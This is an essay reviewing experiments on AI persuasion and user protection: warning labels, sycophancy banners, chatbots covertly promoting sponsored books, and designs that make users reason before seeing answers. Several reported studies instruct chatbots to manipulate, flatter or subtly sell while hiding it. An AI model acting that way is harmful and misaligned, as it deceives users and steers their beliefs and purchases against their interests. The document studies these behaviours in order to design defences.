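A general warning, unlike disclosure of a specific aim, doesn't depend on someone knowing that aim and reporting it honestly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a language model, some participants read a short text explaining that these models make mistakes, may present one side of an issue, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate".

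In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined their opinions with their choice of which of two charities should receive a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial position, or in a random direction if the person started near the middle.

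The warning reduced the shift in attitudes by 1.8 points in the first experiment (interval 0.7 to 2.9) and by 3.2 points in the second (−0.04 to 6.5). In the second experiment, people who were also told which side the chatbot would argue shifted 3.5 points less than people given no warning (0.1 to 6.9), so the extra detail made no detectable difference. Pooling everything, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the shift by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). General trust in generative AI changed by −0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which they could not distinguish from zero (−2.4 to 0.7).

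The 48% is an average of percentages. When the researchers averaged the reductions in points instead, they got 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The two methods weight the topics differently, so designers should not expect a warning to halve the shift on every topic. However, part of the 8.4 points is probably not persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and the chatbot always pushed such people towards the middle. A warning cannot prevent that part of the shift, so the percentage may understate the share of persuasion the warning prevented. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but the similar result in Britain makes a large reduction more believable.

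Other general cautions have failed. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans and had ChatGPT argue against a belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some people first read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that they should treat these systems as helpful tools, not the final word. This caution had no detectable effect. Others read that ChatGPT's training material was slanted against their own political party. A stronger version of this warning also described the political donations of OpenAI's chief executive and included a photograph of him with a politician from the other side.

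That stronger version made the chatbot 28% less persuasive (16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the mistaken belief fell from 34% to 22%. Both texts mentioned bias, but only the stronger one gave readers a reason to think that the chatbot was against them. Those readers responded by writing more and arguing harder. Because the chatbot was defending the economists' consensus, the warning in this case helped people keep a mistaken belief.

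### Labels that describe flattery

A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side, so she may not see it as trying to persuade her. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label still helps. In this preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified.

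One group saw no label, and each of the others saw a banner above the whole chat. The first banner said only "This chatbot is AI, not human". The second said the chatbot was an AI and added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third also warned that such agreement harms relationships and well-being. The table gives the differences from the unlabelled group in standard deviations (Cohen's d), with 95% intervals for the last two rows.

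| Outcome | AI label | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy and harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
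| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The AI label had no detectable effect. The other two labels made people trust the chatbot less, but did not reliably change what they thought of their own behaviour or what they meant to do about it.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its evidence. Before collecting data, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that mattered, and planned to conclude that a label had no meaningful benefit only if the interval around its estimated effect ruled out a benefit that large. The sycophancy label fails that test on both of the last two outcomes, where it may have helped by as much as 0.19 and 0.17, respectively. Its estimated effects on how objective the chatbot seemed (0.11) and on people's belief that they were right (0.08) are also similar, though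 only the first is statistically significant.

Still, any protection from the labels was probably small. If people's ratings of their own rightness had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, even a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations would be only 0.3 points. In the earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who used an agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point higher than people who used a disapproving one. The labels trial had no group that used an impartial chatbot, so it cannot show what share of the flattery's influence a label removed.

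Ibrahim and colleagues cite two other disappointing results. *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

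The lesson may instead have failed because a general lesson about ChatGPT's mistakes does little to help people work out which of its answers are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warning labels may fail because they give users a false sense of understanding how the system works, which earlier research found makes people rely more on AI advice.

### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that tested disclosure in a shop. The 2,012 participants, all American e-book readers, chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five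 leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one (95% interval) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing them first | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) | 35.1% |
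| Chatbot instructed to persuade subtly and hide it | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average over everyone. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

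Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot had instructions to persuade. It then wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It also added caveats to the other books or described them in flat, unappealing terms. These two behaviors best predicted whether someone chose a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary them directly. Outright false claims were rare, so a rule requiring accuracy would have prevented little of this.

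In the disclosure group, people learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. They chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often than people who got the same sales talk without disclosure, but the difference was not significant. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. Without disclosure, the sales talk had raised the rate of choosing sponsored books by 34.4 points compared with neutral descriptions, so disclosure probably removed about a sixth of that effect, and at most a little over a third. The comparison is also weakened because the researchers recruited the two groups in different months.

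Much of this may be because the label marked only one book, while the chatbot was slanting its descriptions of all of them. A shopper who discounts the praise for the sponsored thriller still has only a dull sentence about each alternative. Some models also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A better notice might say that the chatbot has instructions to make the other books sound worse, or show the catalogue's own descriptions beside the chatbot's.

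After choosing, people could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions, so persuaded shoppers seemed to value their choices about as much as other shoppers did. Everyone then learned which books were sponsored and decided again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that people learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels. People may pay more attention to a warning when more is at stake than a free novel, such as when they are choosing insurance.

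### Users' ratings are a poor guide to influence

A company could test a label by asking users whether they trust the chatbot less, but the flattery trial suggests that this would make the label look more protective than it is. Similarly, in the shopping experiments, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than people who used search but no more confident that the book suited them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred the AI advice, but that neither kind changed what they did when money was at stake.

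Warnings can also change what people do without changing what they report. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a trial with about 150 people, some of whom were warned as a chatbot used a manipulative tactic. Those who were warned complied with the chatbot less often, but they did not flag more of its tactics or report being more aware of them. A survey of these users would have missed the benefit. Ratings are still somewhat informative, since people who trusted AI more also complied more. But the correlation was only 0.22, so trust accounted for about 5% of the variation in compliance, and the researchers measured trust after the conversation, which may have affected it.

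### Why some warnings work and others do not

The trials differ in several ways at once.

| Notice | Subject | Chatbot's position | When people saw it | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General persuasion warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Politics | Against the user, in most cases | Before | About half removed |
| Aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Politics | For a set policy | Before and during | About half removed |
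| Bias against the user's party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Economics | Against the user | Before | 28% removed |
| General caution about bias (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Economics | Against the user | Before | None detected |
| Sycophancy label (Ibrahim and colleagues) | The user's own quarrel | With the user | During | None detected |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels (Salvi and colleagues) | Books | For certain books | Before and during | Small, not significant |

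Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery is hard to resist because it is about the user herself. Earlier research found that flattery from people continues to work on those who recognise it as insincere. The labels also left users feeling as understood and cared for as before, so the warning may have changed their opinion of the chatbot without changing the feelings through which it influenced them. But the personal nature of flattery cannot explain why labels failed in the shop. It also doesn't easily explain Marvel and Ju's result, which concerned politics, unless confidence in one's political judgement counts as a view of oneself.

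Whether the chatbot opposes or supports the user seems to matter more. Someone who discounts a chatbot's message falls back on her own opinion. The chatbot loses influence if it was arguing against that opinion, but if it was agreeing with her, she still thinks she was right about the quarrel. A shopper choosing among novels she has never heard of has no opinion to fall back on. This would explain most of the table without assuming that anyone ignored a warning.

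This explanation is incomplete, because discounting the flattery should at least remove the extra confidence that flattery adds. People may discount the compliments but keep the one-sided facts, which hardened opinions in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Chandra and colleagues likewise found that even a perfectly rational user who knows that chatbots flatter can still spiral into false beliefs. Alternatively, many users may already allow for some flattery, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, so that a label adds little. But trust fell when people saw the labels, so some of them must have learned something from the labels.

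Existing data from Britain could provide a partial test of the idea that warnings work only when a chatbot argues against a person's view. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued for its policy even to people who already supported it. The researchers found no evidence that initial support changed the effect of disclosure, which counts somewhat against that idea. However, the tests they describe concerned anger and counterarguing. Directly comparing attitude change among supporters and opponents of the policy would be more informative.

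Timing is a third difference. People read all the successful warnings before the conversation, when they could still prepare to resist, whereas the sycophancy labels appeared only in a banner. But advance notice is not enough, since the AI card, the general caution about bias and the shop's warning also came in advance. It may not be necessary either, if the result from *AI Watchdog* holds up in a larger trial.

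The successful notices also used different wording. They described someone trying to change the reader's mind, or a source biased against her side, whereas "It may agree with and validate you" describes a habit that many people would find pleasant. The chatbot in the experiment had explicit instructions to take the user's side, and a banner saying so might have worked better.

### An experiment that would decide

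To separate these explanations, researchers could use one chatbot and vary the other differences independently. Each person would rate either a political issue or their own part in a quarrel, talk to the chatbot, and rate it again. The chatbot would argue for the person's initial view in half of the conversations and against it in the other half. A third of the people would see no notice, a third would read one beforehand, and a third would see the same words in a banner. The notice would state the chatbot's actual instruction, either to agree with the person or to change their mind. Another group would chat about something unrelated, so that researchers could measure how much influence a notice could remove.

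If the subject explains the split, notices should work on political issues whichever side the chatbot takes. If opposition explains it, they should work when the chatbot disagrees with the user, in quarrels as well as in politics. If timing explains it, reading the notice beforehand should work better than the banner in every case. And if clearly stating the chatbot's instruction explains it, notices should work in every version.

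The experiment would not have to be enormous. Disclosing the chatbot's aim reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations in Britain, while the sycophancy label lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08. Suppose the true gap between an opposing and a supportive chatbot is the difference, 0.17. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires an estimate 2.8 times its standard error. Measuring opinions beforehand reduces the number of people needed, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed in planning their study that earlier opinions would explain 45% of the variation in later ones. Each of the four groups in the comparison (warned or unwarned, with an opposing or a supportive chatbot) would then need

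4 × (2.8 / 0.17)² × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 600 people

That makes about 2,400 in total, fewer than Ibrahim and colleagues recruited. Testing the banner separately would add another 1,200.

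## Designs that keep users thinking for themselves

A warning can make people give less weight to a chatbot's answer, but it doesn't help them work out a better one. Some designers therefore change the conversation so that users do part of the reasoning. A chatbot might ask for the user's guess first, reply with a question, or delay its answer by half a minute. In experiments, designs like these have made people less likely to follow wrong advice, and some have improved people's later performance without help. They also take effort to use, and people tend to prefer systems that save them effort.

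### When relying on a source is reasonable

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading as using an outside source to form, maintain or revise a belief. In the full definition, a person adopts a belief because of what the system said, reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so later. The paper gives the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy food and is told "Waitrose", an upmarket supermarket. She keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see herself as rather posh, although her own values might have led her somewhere cheaper. If the chatbot had compared nearby shops on price and quality, she would have relied on it for the search but chosen the shop herself.

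Taken literally, these conditions also cover a patient who believes her doctor about her blood pressure and takes the tablets for years. Guingrich and colleagues reply that a chatbot generates or frames a claim, whereas a human witness passes on a belief someone already holds. But doctors also frame claims, and a chatbot that gives the height of Everest is only repeating what people know. The conditions identify dependence on a source but don't establish when that dependence is a problem.

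In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) uses "epistemic agency" to mean people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs, which is close to epistemic autonomy. He discusses Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that science does not support this. She is free to change her mind, but AI can make that harder without anyone intending it. Social media algorithms may surround her with people who share the belief she grew up with, or she may keep seeing statistics that link skin colour to success without explaining the cause.

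If agency is what matters, it is reasonable to rely on a source when you have grounds to think it reliable on that kind of question and would change your mind if it turned out to be wrong. Most people trust weather forecasts this way. Reliance weakens autonomy when a person's only reason for a belief is the system's answer, especially if she needs to judge the matter herself, as a juror does. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that handing work to a machine does harm when a learner needed that work to practise a skill, but is not harmful in itself.

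### Before the answer

If people are most open to new information while they are uncertain, a designer can try to use that uncertainty by having the system ask the user for a guess before it answers. Guessing makes the user notice what she doesn't know. If the system then disagrees with her, she has a reason to wonder why.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea before modern chatbots existed. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, and its advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the advice immediately, while others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

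| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after a guess, a wait or a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The slower designs reduced reliance on bad advice, but people still did much worse with bad advice than with none. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and a rough calculation from these averages suggests why: when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once, and 67% with the slower designs. That gap may be noise, but if it is real, the slower designs raise accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lower it by 5 when it is right. They would then improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. Current chatbots probably do better than that on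 everyday questions, though not on obscure ones. So for everyday questions, learning is a stronger reason than accuracy to make people guess first.

The three slower designs did not differ detectably from one another. Buçinca and colleagues had expected people who guessed first to be curious about why the AI disagreed, but found no evidence that guessing worked better than waiting.

In a more recent experiment with GPT-4o, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*) gave 393 Americans conflicting documents about chemical contamination in an invented town, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying a decision, and could use the chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essay score mainly reflected how many valid arguments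 a person used.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall of the documents, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

In the 10-minute groups, people who got the chatbot late did significantly worse than those who had it from the start, so a design that delays help can hurt someone in a hurry. With 30 minutes, those who got it late did better, and the preregistered analysis confirmed that the effect of timing depended on how long people had. However, no two 30-minute groups differed significantly in essay score, so the claim that starting with a chatbot impairs reasoning is tentative. The result for memory is a little firmer, because people who had the chatbot throughout recalled significantly less than those who never had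 it. Errors by the chatbot probably don't explain this, since the researchers never saw it misrepresent a document in testing.

A chatbot can also ask users to plan a task or come up with ideas before it helps. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 297 workers write two professional briefs with an AI system. For the first brief, some had to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the system produced a draft. They wrote better briefs, and they kept the advantage on the second brief without the prompts. There was also some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. The researchers did not preregister the study. The participants' own goals also went into the AI's instructions, so the better briefs partly reflect better instructions. Kewenig and colleagues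 also describe an experiment in which students had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model. These students had no immediate advantage, but they gained the most on a later task without AI.

In a guess-first design, a sycophantic chatbot may agree with the user's guess unless the software hides the guess until the model has drafted its answer. The nutrition experiment could not test for this risk because its simulated AI gave the same advice whatever people guessed.

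### While the system answers

A chatbot can reply with a question that leads the user towards a conclusion instead of stating it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have learning modes that work partly like this. If users stop being open to other views once they get an answer, asking them questions first should keep them open for longer.

Much of the evidence comes from education. Maier and colleagues describe a field experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT. They did better during practice but worse in the exam than students who had practised without AI. A version that guided students without giving them full answers prevented that loss. Maier and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model asked people questions to draw out their own ideas. This preserved the quality of the ideas and people's sense of ownership, but it took more effort.

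These results don't show whether questions protect people's beliefs about the world. Belief in conspiracy theories fell in the conversations about the Trump shooting, which relied more on open questions, but the chatbot also argued and gave facts, so the questions may have contributed little. A question can also lead the user as strongly as a statement. For example, "Why do you think the government hid the results?" presupposes that the government hid them.

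Another approach requires no extra work from the reader. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system that predicted what a person would probably choose and explained why its own choice was different. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's ability to decide on their own, compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice, without making their decisions less accurate. This contrast can make someone doubt an answer she thought she knew, which ought to make her more receptive. But it depends on predicting her mistake correctly, which is easier for common misconceptions than for unusual ones.

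A chatbot can also give the best reason to doubt its own answer, which is a small-scale version of showing opposing views. Reading it takes a few seconds. But a weak counterargument can make the answer look stronger than it is.

### After the answer

On the uncertainty account, a link or a prompt to double-check comes at the worst time, because the user already has what she wanted. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites findings that people given a challenging task tend to accept a language model's first answer without looking further. Links to sources help the users who open them, but a designer who wants more people to check needs something harder to ignore.

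Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested compulsory questions in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as summarising a news article. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans, for example by leaving out an essential step. After a first look, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither.

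Questions about assumptions did the most to stop people from accepting flawed work, and they did not make the task feel more demanding. They also made people more likely to revise their first opinion of the draft, though this effect was small (0.12 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Adding the "what if" questions did not improve the results further. Only 45 people finished in the assumptions group, against 60 in the group without questions, which could mean that impatient people dropped out, but this is less likely because 59 finished in the group that answered both kinds.

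Maier and colleagues left the answers available and gave people feedback on how they used help. In their preregistered experiment, 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without help. Most practised with an AI assistant that gave general guidance by default and a full solution on request. Between exercises, some saw a message about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills, with a prompt to reflect on whether they understood. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole solution.

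The feedback cut the odds of requesting a full solution by 53% and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by 51%. People who would otherwise have requested half of the solutions and got half of the test right would instead request about 32% and score about 60%. The points had no detectable effect on requests or test answers. People may often ask for the answer because they don't realise what they are losing, in which case information would help more than a reward. But the test covered the skill participants had just practised, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about the news faces no test and may not care how often she lets it decide.

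### One question, two designs

Suppose a woman has had a cold for five days, her mucus has turned green, and she asks a chatbot whether she needs antibiotics. She probably doesn't, because viruses cause colds, antibiotics don't work on viruses, and mucus often turns green during an ordinary cold. The table shows what she would do under a direct design and under one that combines several of the ideas above.

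| Stage | Direct answer | Question-first design |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent signs | She reads at the end when to see a doctor | She first says whether she has a high fever or trouble breathing. If she does, the chatbot tells her to get medical help and skips the other steps |
| Her own view | She gives none | She guesses "yes", 70% sure, because of the colour. The software hides this from the model for now |
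| Evidence | She reads one sentence about viruses | She reads that viral colds often turn mucus green, and says whether the colour still seems a good reason for antibiotics |
| Answer | She reads "probably not" | She reads "probably not", why the colour misled her, and the best reason for doubt: a cold that lasts over ten days or gets worse after improving may involve bacteria |
| Check | She can open a link | She sees the relevant passage from a health service's website and says how sure she is now |

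The direct design gives her the right answer within seconds, but she may have to ask again if her son's mucus turns green next month. The question-first design takes a few minutes, and she is more likely to learn why the colour means little. That would help her judge the next case, or notice if a chatbot got it wrong.

But if she gives up after the second step, she still holds the false belief, perhaps more firmly because she has stated it. Suppose 100 people start with this belief and a direct answer corrects 80 of them. A question-first design that corrects 90% of those who finish does as well only if at least 89 of the 100 finish. It could therefore correct more people than a direct answer in a paid experiment, where most people finish, but fewer in a product that anyone can close.

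### What the extra effort costs

The annoyance in these trials was usually mild. In the nutrition experiment, people rated the slower designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they were almost as willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78, not a significant difference). People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Workers who had to state their goals wrote better briefs but found the AI less helpful and more demanding. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful than the questions about assumptions, even though the questions about assumptions worked better. As with warning labels, user ratings could lead a company to pick the wrong design.

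People may also misjudge how much time an easier system saves them. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), AI help always reduced effort but did not always save time, and tasks felt shorter because they took less effort. A chatbot that asks questions may therefore seem slower than it is, and users can switch to another in seconds. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that people get around guardrails when an unrestricted system is available. If only one company designs its chatbot to ask questions, it could lose the users it hoped to help.

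The benefits may also go mainly to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who already enjoy reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues compared people who scored high and low on this trait. When the AI was wrong, the slower designs raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But on finding the right ingredient alone, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The unequal benefit may therefore apply mainly to harder tasks. Withholding answers can also discourage weaker learners and make them depend on the system more, according to education research that Maier's team cites.

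Effort isn't valuable for its own sake, and people sometimes learn more from a good example than from struggling. Kewenig's team describes a study in which people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They worked less hard during practice, but later wrote better letters unaided than people who had used web search or received feedback from human editors.

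### Whether friction is paternalistic

The woman with the cold is an adult who asked a question. If the chatbot knows the answer but makes her guess first for her own good, it treats her like a student, which she never agreed to be. Respect for her epistemic agency could count against the design as well as for it, since she may have reasonably decided that she doesn't want to think about antibiotics today.

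Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks argue in *Building Epistemically Healthier Platforms* that people who design information environments have a duty to respect their users' epistemic agency. They imagine someone who thinks euthanasia is the most reasonable option for patients with a certain diagnosis, and so requires doctors to offer only that option explicitly. This would be wrong even if euthanasia were the best option. A chatbot that asks users to guess before it answers is much milder, because it conceals no options and gives the answer a minute later. A tutoring mode that refuses to give the answer at all is closer to what they object to.

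Defenders of friction can point out that every design influences how people form beliefs. Coeckelbergh compares AI's influence to nudging, as when a supermarket displays organic food prominently without forbidding anything else. A chatbot that gives an immediate, confident answer also pushes people towards accepting it. This weakens the objection to friction, but it doesn't show that all designs respect users equally, because it also matters how easily users can refuse.

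Giving users the choice is better, and two of the trials suggest that it need not make the designs much less effective. In the nutrition experiment, one of the slower designs hid the advice until people clicked for it, and its results did not differ detectably from those of the designs that made people wait or guess. In the fractions experiment, although people could get every solution by asking, the feedback reduced how often they asked and improved their test results.

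How designers offer a question-first mode affects who uses it. If people have to switch it on, those who already like reasoning will probably do so, while the people who rely on chatbots most may never see it. If it is on by default with a "just tell me" button, it reaches everyone at first, but many may press the button every time. A sensible compromise would be to default to questions in learning products, where users have come to practise, and to direct answers in general assistants. A general assistant could still explain why a common guess is wrong, which takes little time, and let users ask for questions on subjects they want to think through, such as how to vote. A trial would need to report who turns the mode on and how long they keep using it, because a benefit among volunteers may not carry over to everyone else.

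## Answers that give several views

A direct answer suits the question about antibiotics because the evidence clearly favours one reply. But people also ask chatbots whether a strike was justified or how to vote, and even a system that states only facts then has to choose which ones to mention and how to describe them. A designer can have the system give several views, let the user pick one, or select text that people on opposite sides both approve. Each design reduces the influence of any single slant, but somebody still has to decide which views to include or whose approval counts.

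### Accurate summaries that shift opinion

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an accurate account of history can change people's politics. In a preregistered experiment, 1,912 people in the United States read short summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia's summaries and the rest read summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to write as a historian and teacher, or gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All of the AI summaries were factually accurate.

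Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

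The strongest result is the 0.31-point gap between readers of the liberal and conservative versions, because both versions were accurate. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives.

The evidence that GPT-4o slants its summaries without being told to is weaker. The default version had no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. With random assignment, the group effects should average to roughly the overall effect, so they can't all be zero if the overall effect is real. The study also used Wikipedia as the comparison, and Wikipedia may have its own slant. However, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events also had a liberal framing.

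The effects were small. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that the researchers deliberately chose little-known events. Karell told him that they would probably have found no effect for the attacks of 11 September 2001, about which people already have firm opinions. But people are most likely to look up unfamiliar subjects.

As with paltering, checking each sentence against a source would not catch this slant, because every sentence can be true whether an account of the strike dwells on the workers' wages or on the disruption to the city.

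### Three ways to answer a contested question

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to reflect the variety of human opinion.

The first is Overton pluralism, which means giving every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. A reasonable answer needs only suggestive evidence or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population".

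Under the second design, steerable pluralism, the model answers from a chosen viewpoint, such as that of a school of thought or a religion. Under the third, distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 30% of that population opposes a policy, the model opposes it in 30% of its replies.

Suppose people ask whether their country should raise taxes on flights, and a survey has found that 50% are in favour, 30% are against, and 20% would tax only frequent flyers. The table shows what each design might produce.

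| Design | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Range of reasonable views | Supporters say higher fares would cut emissions and make polluters pay. Opponents say the tax would fall hardest on families who save up for one trip a year. Others would tax only frequent flyers, though that requires a record of everyone's flights |
| A viewpoint the user chooses, here a free-market economist's | The tax should equal the harm that a flight does and no more. A single carbon price for the whole economy would cut emissions more cheaply |
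| The spread of views in the population | One position only. Of every 100 users, about 50 read the case for the tax, 30 the case against it, and 20 the case for taxing frequent flyers |

The first design is the most useful for someone trying to make up her mind, because she can compare the arguments. However, it needs a long answer, which may be more than she wants to read. The second lets her examine one position in depth, and she knows which slant she has asked for. But if she always asks for her own side, she gets much the same one-sided evidence as she would from a sycophantic chatbot. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a model may reduce a group to a stereotype when asked to speak for it.

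The third design is a poor way to advise individuals, since chance decides which argument each of them sees. It also repeats harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. It suits researchers who want to simulate a survey. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two sets of survey questions, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, that researchers use to compare a model's answers with a population's. The design's one advantage for ordinary users is that it preserves variety across the answers they receive as a group, though each user sees only one view.

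Current training seems to push models from the third design towards the first. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that standard post-training makes a model's answers match the spread of human opinion less closely. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* suggests that much of the apparent loss of variety is less worrying than it looks. Before post-training, a model gives different short answers on different attempts, and some of them are irrelevant. Post-training leads it to combine several of these answers into a longer one.

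### Mill's case for hearing dissent

The best-known argument for hearing several views comes from *On Liberty* (1859), by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Reason's *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025) applies it to AI in three parts. People make mistakes, so the view a system leaves out may be the true one. Ideas improve when they meet strong counterarguments, and on complex questions each side may have part of the truth. If nobody questions a correct belief, people forget the reasons for it and it loses its force.

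The third step matters most for chatbots because it applies even to a system that is always right, such as one that tells a pupil only that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. In *AI and Individuality*, Hedoin also draws on Mill to ask how AI affects the way people turn information into knowledge by making ideas their own.

Reason's essay imagines a child with asthma who would benefit from a drug that regulators have approved only for other conditions. Thousands of people have used it successfully, but an AI search lists only the approved treatments. The example supports mentioning the drug but doesn't show how to choose what else to mention. Remedies that don't work also have thousands of satisfied users, so a parent needs to know which treatments have good evidence. The essay also announces that two organisations that campaign for free inquiry are offering $1 million in grants for open-source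 AI projects. Suggested projects include an AI that challenges the user's assumptions and an arena where different models debate in public.

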